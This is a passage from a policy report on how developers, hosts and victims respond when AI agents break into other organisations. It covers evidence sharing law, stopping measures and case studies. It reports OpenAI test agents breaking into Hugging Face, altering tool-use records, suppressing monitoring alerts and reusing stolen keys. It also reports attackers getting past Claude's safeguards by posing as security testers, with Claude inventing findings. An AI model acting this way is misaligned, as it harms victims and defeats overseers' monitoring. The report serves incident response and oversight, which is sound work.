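The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe log fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks that one agent hands to another, and that six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, and a developer's internal test would probably fall outside them anyway.

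A log also has to be trustworthy. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing an agent's full context, meaning all the text available to the model, because some of it may exist only while the agent runs. They recommend storing it in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, and warn that a compromised agent may change logs to hide what it did. OpenAI says it saw its models try to alter the record of tool use, but none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Records are safest when separate software writes them where the agent can't reach them.

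### What the law lets companies share

The law did not cause the delay in making the match in July. OpenAI's transcripts came from its own tests, so it had no customer's privacy to protect. Making a match is harder when the agent belongs to a customer, because the company then has to consider that customer's privacy.

In the United States, the main restriction on sharing evidence is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. Congress wrote it long before AI services existed, and how far it covers prompts and model outputs is unsettled, so a cautious developer will assume that it covers them.

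Under the Act's exceptions, a provider may disclose contents if the customer consents, which the operator of a hijacked agent probably would, or if disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. The emergency exception applies if the provider believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, and it allows disclosure only to a government agency. Stolen code and passwords don't meet that test. An attack on a hospital might, but the provider still couldn't use this exception to send the contents to the hospital.

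This Act lets a provider give a private party records other than contents, such as a customer's name and billing details, but the provider generally needs legal process, consent or another exception before giving them to the government. An American host could therefore name its customer to Hugging Face more freely than to the FBI, although its contracts and other privacy laws may still forbid it.

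A government agency, unlike a victim organisation, can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. It can renew the request once for another 90 days.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act") removes some of these obstacles. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may share a "cyber threat indicator" with another company or the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase overrides the Stored Communications Act for anything that counts as an indicator.

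CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, defines a cyber threat indicator as information necessary to describe or identify such things as malicious reconnaissance or a method of defeating a security control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. That may not matter much for break-ins by agents, because the definition of a cybersecurity threat in the U.S. Code (2020) does not require a human attacker or an operator who intended the harm. It covers an action through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data.

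From the July incident, the hostname, the staging account and a description of how the agents got in would probably all qualify. A whole transcript probably would not, because much of it isn't needed to describe the threat, but a few lines of reasoning that show how the agent got past a control might. It is doubtful whether a customer's name would qualify. It could come under a catch-all for other attributes of a threat, but that clause excludes anything another law forbids the company to disclose.

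Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat. The recipient must secure the information and follow any lawful limits the sender sets on its use. In return, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) bars lawsuits over the sharing, and a separate clause exempts the sharing from antitrust law. These protections do not shield an operator from a lawsuit over the break-in, and they create no duty to share information, warn anyone or act on a warning.

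State governments are not allowed to use shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activity". This offers limited reassurance to an operator that fears a case like California's against OpenAI, because the state would be alleging that the activity was unlawful.

The Act is in force in early December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, when its original ten-year term ended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again for several days after 30 January 2026, and then extended it to the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

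The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, accuses the agency CISA of having threatened free speech and will support a long extension only with new limits on it, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The administration's senior cyber officials want the Act renewed without changes, as do 35 business groups that wrote to Congress on 1 November.

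A lapse would remove the override and the protections against lawsuits. It would not make sharing illegal, but each company would have to check every other law that might apply. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised companies to keep reviewing their sharing practices even after the first renewal. The Congressional Research Service says the exchange of information and technical help between companies may collapse without the Act. That seems too strong for two companies dealing with a break-in that affects both, because they have their own reasons to talk. A company with no stake in the incident, such as a host that holds one useful record, is more likely to wait for its lawyers.

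### European data protection law

European law focuses on personal data rather than communications. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can cover network addresses, account names and anything about identifiable people in a prompt, so a company needs a legal basis to share them. That basis can be legitimate interest, which under the regulation's preamble includes processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network security, such as preventing unauthorised access. Sending data outside the EU requires further safeguards.

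The test of necessity favours sharing a short list of indicators over a full log. It also conflicts with the forensic advice to record everything. Pustozerova and colleagues say researchers have yet to study in depth how to balance detailed logs against data minimisation, the GDPR's rule against holding more personal data than a purpose needs. They separate what a company should log from what it should disclose, which is a workable way to handle the conflict. The company keeps the full record under tight access controls and shares only the part that answers the recipient's question.

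### Lawyers and trade secrets

A company may prefer not to share evidence even when the law allows it, especially if its investigators are assisting outside lawyers, as CrowdStrike did in OpenAI's case. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A company that gives such material to a victim that might sue it risks losing the protection against other parties too.

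Privilege covers the lawyers' communications and analysis but not the underlying facts, so a hostname does not become privileged just because a company told its lawyer about it. The protection can also fail, as it did in 2020 when a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

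The 2015 Act also limits the loss of privilege when a company shares indicators, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. But the privilege clause concerns material given to the federal government, so it helps less when an operator wants to write to a victim. The practical answer is to keep two sets of documents, so that engineers exchange facts with the other company on the first day while conclusions about cause and fault go to the lawyers.

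Reasoning traces raise a further problem because they can be trade secrets. They may reveal how a developer trains its models or designs its tests, and a competitor with enough of them could use them to train its own model. OpenAI has withheld raw reasoning from its customers since 2024, partly for competitive reasons. The 2015 Act does not help a victim organisation obtain these traces. According to the U.S. Code, it leaves trade secret rights intact and gives federal agencies no power to demand information.

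At first, a victim organisation usually needs to know only what the agent took, where that went and whether the agent is still running. The operator can answer these questions from the agent's traces without handing them over. The victim then has to rely on answers it can't check, which is acceptable for the first few hours but not for a final account. An outside reviewer can check the answers later under a confidentiality agreement, as METR did with OpenAI's transcripts.

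### What an incident report should contain

*Beyond Predictable Paths* is the most detailed proposal so far for what to record about an agent. Its two lead authors, who drew on 23 experts from universities and companies, wrote it for incidents in which someone attacks an agent. But they say the description of the agent could also be used where the AI caused the incident, and cite the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

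The proposal has 17 elements in three groups:

- The agent and its path to the incident: messages between agent and user, reasoning text, the source or version of outside data, everything the agent read and wrote, and its autonomy both as designed and as exercised.
- Its capabilities: the limits of what it should trust, the tools it had, the tools it used (with inputs and responses), its actions on the operating system, its identity, the chain of people or agents that handed it the task, and the tokens it used to log in.
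- Its components: the planned arrangement of agents, the arrangement that actually ran, the protocols that co-ordinated them, and the messages they exchanged.

The most useful idea in the list is the repeated contrast between how a system was designed to work and how it actually worked. OpenAI's test agents were designed to work separately and offline, so a report that covered only the design would have missed the message board and the incident itself.

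The list has gaps when used for cross-organisation incidents. The operator or the developer holds the information for almost every element, so a victim organisation could fill in hardly any of it. The list has no separate entry for the model and its version, which a victim needs to know before it can contact the right developer. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory. They warn that detailed reports can leak secrets, and that someone might attack a company just to force it to produce a revealing report. The list is therefore more useful for the full investigation than on the first day.

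### A first-day evidence package

The first message can be much shorter. Suppose a payroll company finds at 09:00 UTC on a Tuesday that someone used an employee's access token overnight to copy its source code. The commands came without a break for almost ten hours, which suggests an agent. By 15:00 the company sends the following to the hosting company whose address it saw and to the security teams of the largest AI developers.

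| Item | In this example | How the recipient can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | 23:10 Monday to 08:55 Tuesday, UTC, with the clock's likely error | To narrow the search |
| Network traces | Two source addresses and an unfamiliar hostname | To find the machine, or recognise its own |
| Accounts | The employee's account and an outside storage account that received the code | To link this incident to others |
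| Cancelled credential | The access token, which no longer works | To search transcripts for an exact string |
| Distinctive names | Three files that the intruder created | To search again if the token does not appear |
| Status | Access cut at 09:20, stolen code still in the storage account | To judge the urgency |
| Requests | Search, preserve records, stop the agent, reply | To start work without a meeting |
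| Contact and limits | An engineer's phone number, and permission to use the data for this investigation only | To reply quickly and protect the data |

The cancelled token is the best search term. It is long and random, so it should appear in the transcript of the agent that used it and almost nowhere else, and it no longer gives access to anything. The company should say whether the token was ever exposed online, because that would make a match less convincing. The note about the clock is needed because companies' clocks can differ, which Pustozerova and colleagues list among the technical difficulties of reporting.

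The package contains no customer data, full logs or opinions about fault, so it should be easier to clear with lawyers. Most of it would probably count as indicators under the 2015 Act. It would also have included all three kinds of detail that produced the match on 20 July.

A developer that receives it could answer in stages:

1. Within an hour, it confirms receipt, checks that the sender is genuine and stops any automatic deletion of relevant logs. The check matters because a rival could send a false report to get a customer cut off, or to find out who the customer is.
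2. Within four hours, it replies "match", "no match" or "cannot tell", and lists the systems it searched, including its own tests. If there is a match, it says whether the agent is still running.
3. Within a day, it gives the model and version, the agent's instructions in summary, what the agent took and where copies are, and whether it entered other organisations.

These times are ambitious but plausible. OpenAI took roughly a day to get from its own alert to the match, without a list of search terms from a victim.

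If the agent belongs to a customer, the developer can confirm the match and close the account without naming anyone or releasing any prompts. If planted instructions hijacked the agent, the operator should send back the planted text so that others can look for it.

How reliable a "no match" result is depends on which logs were searched. On 17 July, a search of OpenAI's customer traffic alone would have found nothing. If every large developer has searched both its customer traffic and its internal runs and found nothing, the most likely explanations are an open-weight model or a customer whose requests nobody stored. The payroll company should then concentrate on the host and the storage platform, which may be the only outside parties able to act.

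## What the developer can stop, and why it may not

A developer that finds a match in its logs has six main ways to stop the agent, from ending a single run to locking away the model. The broader measures stop more agents but also interrupt more legitimate work.

### Six ways to stop an agent

The table refers to the four kinds of incident: (a) a developer's own agent acts uninstructed, (b) a customer's agent attacks, (c) a third party hijacks an agent, and (d) an agent runs on an open-weight model elsewhere. The speeds are rough estimates for a developer that already knows which agent to stop.

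| Measure | Speed | Legitimate use it interrupts | Kinds it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one run | Seconds to minutes | One task | (a); partly (b) and (c) |
| Revoke credentials or an API key | Minutes | Everything else that uses the same key | (a), (b), (c) |
| Suspend a customer | Minutes per account, but days to find every account | All of the customer's work | (b), (c) |
| Block a type of task | At once with an existing filter, hours or days with a new one | Similar work by honest users | (b), (c); also (a) if the filter covers tests |
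| Withdraw a model | Hours to days | All work on that model | (a), (b), (c) |
| Lock away the weights | Days | All research and services that need the model | (a), (b), (c), but only by preventing a restart |

Ending a run works best when the developer also controls the machines the agent runs on. A customer's agent usually runs on the customer's computers, so the developer can only refuse its next request to the model. Even when the agent is the developer's own, ending its run may not remove what it installed elsewhere. In July, according to OpenAI, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. If one agent's run had ended, another could have kept using the program.

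An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software to the developer's service. Revoking it cuts the software off from the model, though an attacker with several keys can switch to another. An agent may also hold credentials for other systems, and revoking those is less reliable if the agent can make new ones. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July. Two weeks later, other agents found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a cache, and used it to give themselves administrator access again.

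If a third party has hijacked a customer's agent, suspending the whole account punishes a company that has done nothing wrong. Revoking only that agent's key is usually enough, if the customer gives each agent its own key.

Developers block types of task with classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI uses them on the models it sells, but it had switched them off for the July tests to measure what its models could do. It says they would have flagged the test's high-risk outputs. Another safeguard has a second model review an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI checked. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its safeguards on an incident it already understood. Filters also obstruct honest users, as Hugging Face found when they blocked its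 investigation.

A developer may withdraw a model by choice or because a government orders it to. It then has to find every running copy, which took OpenAI until 29 July even though only a few of its staff had been using the research model. Withdrawing a popular model would interrupt thousands of businesses, so its developer has a strong reason to try everything else first.

OpenAI moved the research model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect the weights. Locking the stored files doesn't stop a copy that a machine has already loaded, so these measures mainly prevent a person or an agent from starting the model again.

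### Why open-weight models are out of reach

All six measures rely on something the developer controls: the machines, the customer accounts, the service that receives requests, or the only copies of the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs none of these. The developer can delete the download page, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. It can withdraw the licence, which may give it grounds to sue but doesn't stop a running program. If it releases a safer version, an attacker can keep using the old one, and can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

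The developer of GLM-5.2 could not have blocked Hugging Face, or an attacker, from using the model in July.

Closed models are different, at least the largest ones. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a disagreement over whether such a model could escape its developer's control by copying itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, said that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of Anthropic's most capable models running "in the wild", since they need machines that essentially exist only in data centres. Tait's point makes thousands of copies on ordinary computers very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a copy on data-centre machines that an agent has rented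 or broken into. Developers therefore have good reason to guard the weights.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

The best-documented case of a developer stopping a customer's attack dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

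The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking into it.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. It says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the pattern of requests over time led to detection, rather than any single request. At its peak, the activity reached several operations per second, far too fast for a person. Anthropic gives no start date, so readers cannot tell how long detection took.

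During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. This stops each account as early as possible, but it warns an attacker who has others. Anthropic notified the authorities and industry partners, and told affected organisations "as appropriate". It does not name the authorities or say how many of the 30 or so targets it told.

Those notifications mattered because closing the accounts could not undo the intrusions. The attackers' tools ran outside Anthropic's service, and most were ordinary open-source programs. In one operation, Claude created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. The company sees only how people use Claude, so it could not know whether the group carried on with another model.

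The logs were also less reliable as evidence because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have working credentials when it didn't. A developer relying on such a log could report a break-in that never happened, so it should check with the supposed victim before treating the break-in as fact.

Tracking attackers has since become a large part of the job. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 codes for tracked actors under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

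### The developer as first responder

The espionage case shows why a developer should often act first. Each target could see only the attack on itself, whereas Anthropic could see the whole campaign as it ran through Claude. It could close an account without a court order or anyone's consent. It also knew enough about its model to suspect that some of the reported successes were false. Anyone else would have had to start by asking Anthropic for its logs.

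But a developer can respond quickly only if it soon notices that its agents are involved. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were probably involved, and Anthropic took at least 85 days to identify the earliest of its incidents.

A developer may also notice warning signs and decide not to act. OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June that they did not need to stop the test, and the company resumed such tests on 7 July, two days after the partial shutdown. The people judging the risk worked for the company that wanted the results. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, blamed the people at OpenAI who decided to continue after the warning signs appeared, rather than a rogue AI.

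This conflict of interest is worst in kind (a), where the developer has the most power to stop the agent but is also the source of the attack. Every fact it discloses may help someone sue it. In kind (b) the developer's interests are closer to the victim's. Anthropic could say it had disrupted a foreign espionage campaign, although it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed to prevent the campaign from starting. In kind (c) the developer may lose a customer by cutting off the agent, but it has less reason to withhold information.

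These objections apply less to stopping an agent than to deciding whether to stop it, telling the victims and investigating the cause. One remedy is to settle some of those decisions in advance. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October US agencies advised AI companies to adopt "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. The agencies also want senior executives to hear the risks and be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The advice is voluntary, and an executive has even more reason than an engineer to care about a delayed product. But an executive who has heard the risks cannot later say that nobody passed on the warning, as happened at OpenAI in early July.

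### Who investigates the developer

When a developer is accused of judging its own case, the usual answer is to bring in outside investigators. In the same article for CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. The critics ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity or incident response firms.

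OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, an incident response firm, as well as METR and Redwood. An incident response firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network, but it may have little experience of explaining a model's reasoning. The volume of material is another difficulty. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was so much data to sift through.

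Painter's testimony helps explain why the work needs specialists, but it also gives the critics a better argument. METR used one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the evidence. If the developer and the investigator both depend on the developer's models, a flaw in those models could mislead both.

The main problem is that the developer chooses the investigator and agrees what it may examine, and hiring a larger or better-known firm would not solve it. CrowdStrike has many other customers and so depends less on any one AI company, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. METR could publish its own report, but it needs access to unreleased models, which only a few companies can give. Neither could force OpenAI to hand over a document.

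Some members of Congress want the government to appoint investigators instead. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in September that Senator Ed Markey had proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. A bipartisan bill followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Such a board could choose its own questions, including the ones OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out. But it would probably arrive weeks after the attack, so it could not replace the developer's response.

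Outside checks can also take place before an incident. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Cantwell and Rounds have urged the administration to require independent testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in November that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If this monitoring covers only models intended for release, it would have missed the research model behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

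### How OpenAI changed its incident response

In its August report, OpenAI announced changes meant to leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call. The most specific concerns alerts from the systems that monitor its models' reasoning and actions:

1. The monitoring system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. They may end the experiment.
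3. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

The third step reverses the burden of proof. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so staff would have had to pause the test without needing a further reason. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 13:03 UTC, even if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes, but OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. Both alerts came from conventional security monitoring, so the rule would have helped only if OpenAI had also applied it to that system.

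OpenAI is also developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. A new protocol will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised co-ordination between agents and attempts to get round another company's security. It will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The protocol addresses the failure in early July, when word of the message board did not reach the responsible leaders.

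Much of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI promises to co-ordinate notifications to affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline for telling a victim and does not commit to telling a public authority. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review the changes. The committee has some distance from management, but neither body is outside OpenAI.

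The new system also depends on monitors that agents may learn to defeat, and a rule triggered by an alert does nothing if the agent has suppressed that alert. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

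### California's lawsuit and the price of disclosure

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares.

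Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting each person a statement misled. The surrender of profits and a court order over how OpenAI tests its models probably matter more than the penalties.

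Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

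Those reports show why disclosure is risky for a developer. Bonta uses OpenAI's October report on disabled monitoring as evidence against the company. Other states had reacted sooner. A coalition wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency, as the Iowa Attorney General announced, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August, less than five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. A company that sees this happen to a competitor may publish less, particularly about near-misses that nobody outside has noticed.

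Silence also carries legal risk, however. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is part of California's case. If the court treats the missing 53 or more as evidence that OpenAI misled the public, companies could lose more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Other companies that said less have also been sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit by four organisations, names Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and draws heavily on press reports.

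The effect on a developer's willingness to act is easier to predict. A warning that staff recorded and then overruled, like the one on 27 June, is damaging evidence, so companies have a stronger reason to pause early. But they also have a reason not to record warnings, or to monitor less closely so that fewer arise. A law could counter this by requiring developers to keep monitoring records and by reducing penalties for those that promptly tell their victims. It would also need to punish concealment heavily enough that developers were better off reporting.

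Congress has not settled on an approach. On 2 December, Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over the break-ins and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that federal agencies aren't enforcing existing laws.

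## What cloud and hosting providers can stop

A host can stop an agent without knowing which model it uses or who trained it, because the agent's program needs a machine and a network connection. This makes hosts the main alternative when the developer can't help. Hosts include cloud providers that rent out whole machines, companies that run customers' programs for them, and platforms that only store files.

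### What a host can see

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account, how much computing power the account uses and which internet addresses its machines communicate with. It usually doesn't know what the machines are working on. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises to access customers' content only to provide its services or comply with the law. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, and customers can encrypt stored files with keys that the provider doesn't hold.

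If an agent's program runs on a rented machine but its model runs elsewhere, the provider sees encrypted connections to the developer's service. If an open-weight model runs on the machine itself, the provider sees heavy use of graphics processors, as it would with any other AI customer. The provider does not normally see the agent's instructions in either case.

Outgoing traffic is more revealing, because a machine that suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar addresses stands out. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes attacks by agents as noisy and fast. But an agent that logs in to a single target with stolen credentials is much harder for the provider to notice.

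A Google Cloud project is a group of resources that a customer manages together. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* describes algorithms that flag suspicious projects based on the types of resources in use, the customer's history and the typical behaviour of malicious projects.

### From an abuse report to a suspension

Hosts' contracts give them broad powers. AWS's acceptable-use policy (2021) forbids customers from violating the security of any network or computer. Its customer agreement makes them responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. A break-in by a customer's AI agent therefore breaches the terms even if nobody ordered it, and AWS can act without first establishing what anyone intended. Google Cloud says its own policy applies to customers' use of AI agents.

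At AWS, a report from a victim organisation normally goes through these steps:

1. The victim fills in a web form or emails the Trust & Safety team. It need not be an AWS customer. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* ask for the source and target addresses, the times with their time zone, and extracts from logs.
2. AWS confirms receipt automatically, reviews the report and works out which customer is responsible, partly from who was using the address at the time.
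3. AWS sends that customer a notice. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, it may include the victim's log extracts.
4. The customer fixes the problem or disputes the report. If it doesn't respond within 24 hours, AWS may block its resources or suspend its account, though a customer can ask for more time.
5. If the customer can't or won't stop the activity, AWS may suspend service. It tries to disable only the resources involved.
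6. AWS tells the victim when it has resolved the report, but not who the customer was.

This procedure suits a customer whose machine has been hijacked and who will want to fix it, but it is poorly suited to an attack by an agent. The customer has 24 hours to reply, and in July OpenAI's agents took about half that time to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. If the customer is the attacker, the notice also warns them and may reveal what the victim has found out.

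AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party. A victim should therefore ask for an emergency suspension at the top of its report to AWS. It should also leave out any log lines that it wouldn't want the attacker to read.

Google Cloud can also suspend a project without warning if a violation creates an emergency. Otherwise it emails the owner, who must fix the problem immediately. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* say that suspending a project suspends all its workloads. The table gives the times published for the main steps by these two companies and by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

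| Provider | Step | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customer answers a notice | 24 hours |
| AWS | AWS resolves a report | No fixed time |
| Google Cloud | Customer fixes a violation | Immediately |
| Google Cloud | Google answers an appeal | Two business days |
| Google Cloud | Google marks a suspended project for deletion | After nine months |
| Cloudflare | Customer answers a report | 24 hours |

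The Cloudflare figure comes from its *Abuse report obligations*. Most of these deadlines apply to the customer, so a victim organisation can't tell from them how soon an attack will stop.

Shutting a machine down can also destroy evidence, because some of an agent's instructions may exist only in the machine's memory. Where possible, a host should cut the machine's network connection and copy its memory and disks before switching it off.

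Another delay arises when one host rents its machines from another. Google Cloud tells customers whose main business is hosting other people's content or services to set up their own channel for abuse reports. A victim who reports an address to Google may therefore learn that the machine's user is a customer of one of Google's customers.

### The hosts in the July incident

OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four outside services during the July attack. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that the agents used one as a relay and another to store data. They only read from the other two and did not use them in the break-in at Hugging Face.

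The relay was the Modal customer's application, which let anyone on the internet run code on it without a password. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the agents never got beyond this customer's container, the isolated space where its application ran, and that no other customer was affected.

Modal could have stopped the container or blocked its outgoing traffic. Noticing the misuse would have been harder, because the application was meant to run strangers' code. The customer was better placed to prevent the misuse. Modal recommends that customers require a login for anything they expose to the internet and let it contact only the addresses it needs.

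Stopping the container would probably have moved the attack elsewhere rather than ended it. On 12 July an agent used the application to download a private 731 MB file from Hugging Face. That evening, according to OpenAI, an agent fetched the same file through OpenAI's own package server. The agents had also connected the application to Hugging Face's private network, which let them reach data that was otherwise protected. Stopping the container would have cut off that access, at least until they connected another machine.

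Agents used the storage account at Organization 1 as a staging area from 9 to 13 July, accessing it with a user's leaked credential. They kept files there and used it to deliver a malicious software package to OpenAI's package server. This gave them control of the server and the key they needed to make administrator credentials.

Organization 1 could have disabled the account or cancelled the leaked credential. Some hosts already look for leaked credentials, such as Google Cloud, which alerts customers whose keys appear in public. Disabling the account or cancelling the credential before 9 July would have denied the agents their main storage and might have delayed their takeover of the package server. But the agents were also passing files and results through public Hugging Face repositories and text-sharing sites, which they could have used instead.

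Hugging Face was a host as well as the victim. The program that agents had installed on its servers fetched commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform and uploaded the results there. Hugging Face could have deleted the dataset and closed the agents' accounts. That would have interrupted the attack, but the company's first disclosure describes "self-migrating" command channels on public services, so the agents could probably have set up another channel.

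MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how the agent changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. Hugging Face ended the attack by securing its own systems, acting as the victim rather than as a host. A host that the attack passes through can close one route, but it can end the attack only if the agent has no other route or runs on the host's own machines.

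### An open-weight model attacks a hospital

The agent does run on the host's machines in many incidents of kind (d), where an attacker uses an open-weight model. The following example is hypothetical, but on 23 November McCarthy and Ramati reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents.

Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model and rents a machine from provider A through a shell company. At 02:00 its agent enters a hospital's network with a supplier's password and starts copying patient records. Staff notice and cancel the password at 02:40, but the agent keeps looking for other ways in. The hospital can't simply disconnect from the internet, because it receives laboratory results and ambulance data that way.

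Provider A owns the address in the hospital's logs and can cut off the machine within minutes of deciding to. At 02:40 it may be the only party able to act, because the model's developer can't help, the operator is the attacker, and the police may need days to find the group.

Suppose A treats the hospital's report as an emergency and suspends the account three hours later, at 05:40. If the group has only one copy of the agent, the attack stops until the group rents another machine. But if it also has copies with providers B and C, each with the same stolen data and notes, the copy at B takes over when the one at A stops responding.

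The hospital now has to start again. If it needs half an hour to spot each new source and each provider takes three hours to act, the third suspension comes at 12:40, ten hours after the first report. The group may have rented a fourth machine by then.

A could shorten this by immediately blocking traffic from its machine to the hospital and checking which other addresses the machine has communicated with. If A tells B and C which of their addresses are involved by 03:40, and they also need three hours, all three copies could be offline by 06:40. The saving depends on the copies contacting each other directly, because if they communicate through a public website, A may see only a connection to that website.

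Current abuse procedures don't provide for this kind of co-operation. AWS says it shares information only with permission from whoever controls the resource, in this case the attacker. US law would probably let A share the addresses as threat indicators while the 2015 Act remains in force, but A has no duty to do so. Getting many hosts to act at once is also a problem in botnet takedowns.

### Wrongful suspensions

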